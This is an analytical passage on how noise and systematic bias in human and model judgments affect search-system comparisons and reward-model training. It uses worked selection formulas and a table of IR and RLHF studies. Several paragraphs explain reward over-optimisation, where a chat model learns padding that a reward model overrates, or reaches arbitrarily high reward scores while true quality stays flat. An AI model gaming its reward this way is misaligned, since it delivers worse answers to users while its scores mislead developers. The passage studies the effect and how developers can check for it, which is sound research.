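A comparison of systems uses the average error over topics, whereas training against a reward model favours answers whose scores are too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect, which breeders of plants and animals also use. If true quality has variance Q and random error has variance E, choosing the highest-scoring of K candidates gains on average

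true gain = κ × Q / √(Q + E),

where κ depends only on K and is 1.77 for 16 candidates. With Q = E = 1, the formula gives 1.25 points, as in the earlier example of over-optimisation.

Now suppose the score has no random error but rewards padding. Content and padding vary independently among the answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is their sum. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is 1.25 points above the mean in both content and padding. The effect on true quality depends on how much harm the padding does.

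| What the score measures | True gain from choosing the best of 16 |
|---|---|
| Quality exactly | 1.77 |
| Quality plus random error | 1.25 |
| The same, averaged over four independent reward models | 1.58 |
| Content plus harmless padding | 1.25 |
| Content plus padding that costs 0.5 points of quality per unit | 0.62 |
| Content plus padding that costs 1.5 points per unit | −0.62 |

Harmless padding reduces the gain by as much as random error of the same size. Averaging several reward models recovers part of the loss from random error, but none of the loss from padding if all the models reward it. The chat model can also learn to write more padding, but it cannot learn to produce a random error that does not recur. If each additional unit of padding does more harm than the last, quality will rise at first and then fall, which is one way over-optimisation can occur.

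Rare but enormous scoring errors can cause over-optimisation even when they aren't linked to any visible feature. Suppose the score is exact for 99% of answers and far too high, by widely varying amounts, for the other 1%. If a batch contains any of these overrated answers, one of them is chosen, and its quality is only average. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers gains 1.50 points, because 85% of batches contain no such error. The gain falls to 0.92 with 100 answers and 0.02 with 500.

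*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this result for training that penalizes drift from the starting model. If extreme errors are rare enough and independent of quality, training can raise true quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some chat models can reach arbitrarily high reward-model scores while their true quality stays about where it started. Knowing the size of the typical error is therefore not enough to predict whether training will improve true quality.

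Developers can check for this problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the result of picking the highest-scoring of N answers depends only on the average true quality at each level of the score's ranking. As N grows, the chosen answer comes from a smaller and smaller group at the top. From a single pool of answers whose quality is known, a developer can calculate the result for every N up to the size of the pool. In the example with rare errors, this check would show that the top 1% of answers by score were no better than average.

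### Training averages over labels too

One could object that training also averages, and over far more labels than a TREC evaluation has topics. For random error, the objection is right. AlpacaFarm's human raters often disagreed, yet Dubois and colleagues (2023) found that training on their labels produced a better chat model. For leaning, it fails in training just as it would in a comparison. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, analyse training steps that combine a few human labels with many cheap ones from a model. With only the cheap labels, the expected squared error of a step is

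bias² + variance / number of labels.

More labels reduce the second term and leave the first unchanged.

Biased labels can still be useful. Suppose there are unlimited biased labels, with a squared bias of 0.01, and the human labels have no bias but a variance of 1 each. With 100 human labels, either source alone gives an expected squared error of 0.01, and an equal mixture gives 0.005. With 10,000 human labels, the best mixture gives them 99% of the weight. It therefore makes sense to accept some bias while trustworthy labels are scarce. However, the calculation assumes the human labels are unbiased, so it doesn't account for any bias the human raters have.

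Comparing systems also involves selection. If 33 systems were equally good and judges made the random errors in the first example, the top-scoring system's score would be about 0.02 too high. The effect differs in degree, because an evaluation chooses once among a few dozen systems with small average errors, while training chooses repeatedly among a vast number of possible answers with larger errors.

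Using judgments to compare systems is no longer separate from using them for training when developers tune their systems to the judge. Clarke and Dietz (2024) showed this with runs that used a model judge's own grades. Webber and colleagues cite an older example from TREC's 2008 Legal track, where teams relied heavily on human judgments to build their runs, sometimes by training classifiers. Correcting the assessors' errors changed the teams' relative scores considerably.

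### The cases side by side

The table groups the main cases by how people used the labels. The entries under "kind of error" are partly interpretation, because most of the experiments did not measure leaning and random error separately.

| Case | Use of the labels | Kind of error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voorhees, 2000 | Comparing 33 search systems | Mostly random, with several assessors across the topics | Tau 0.938 |
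| Webber and colleagues, 2012, random flips | Comparing search systems | Random | Scores fell by half or more; tau 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Webber and colleagues, 2012, flips that depend on rank | Comparing search systems | Leaning towards conventional systems | Scores nearly right; tau 0.85 to 0.87 |
| *NormasTCU*, 2026, Sabiazinho-4 | Comparing 15 search systems | Mostly leniency towards all systems | Tau 0.92 by nDCG |
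| Carterette and Soboroff, 2010 | Comparing search systems | Too many documents accepted or too many rejected | Generous judges disturbed the ranking more than strict ones |
| Bailey and colleagues, 2008, *Relevance assessment* | Comparing search systems | Outsiders' different standard | Tau 0.73 by average precision |
| Parry and colleagues, 2025 | Comparing neural search systems | Different readings of short queries, possibly overfitting | Tau 0.897; largest changes among systems based on language models |
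| Clarke and Dietz, 2024 | Comparing search systems | Leaning towards a run built with the judge's model | Run placed 5th instead of 28th |
| Han and Kim, 2026 | Comparing nine chat systems | Random error and leanings towards some companies' systems | Tau 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge |
| Webber and Pickens, 2013 | Training a document classifier | Another assessor's idea of relevance | 25% more reading to find the same documents |
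| Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024 | Training a chat model with DPO | Random, 40% of labels reversed | Quality fell from 0.99 to 0.88; the correction restored it |
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | Training reward models | Random, 25% of labels reversed | Over-optimisation, which cautious combinations of models prevented in best-of-many selection |
| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | Comparing training methods | Random reversals and simulated raters' own preferences | Methods in the same order as with human raters |
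| Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | Training a chat model | The same | No better than the starting model when people judged |
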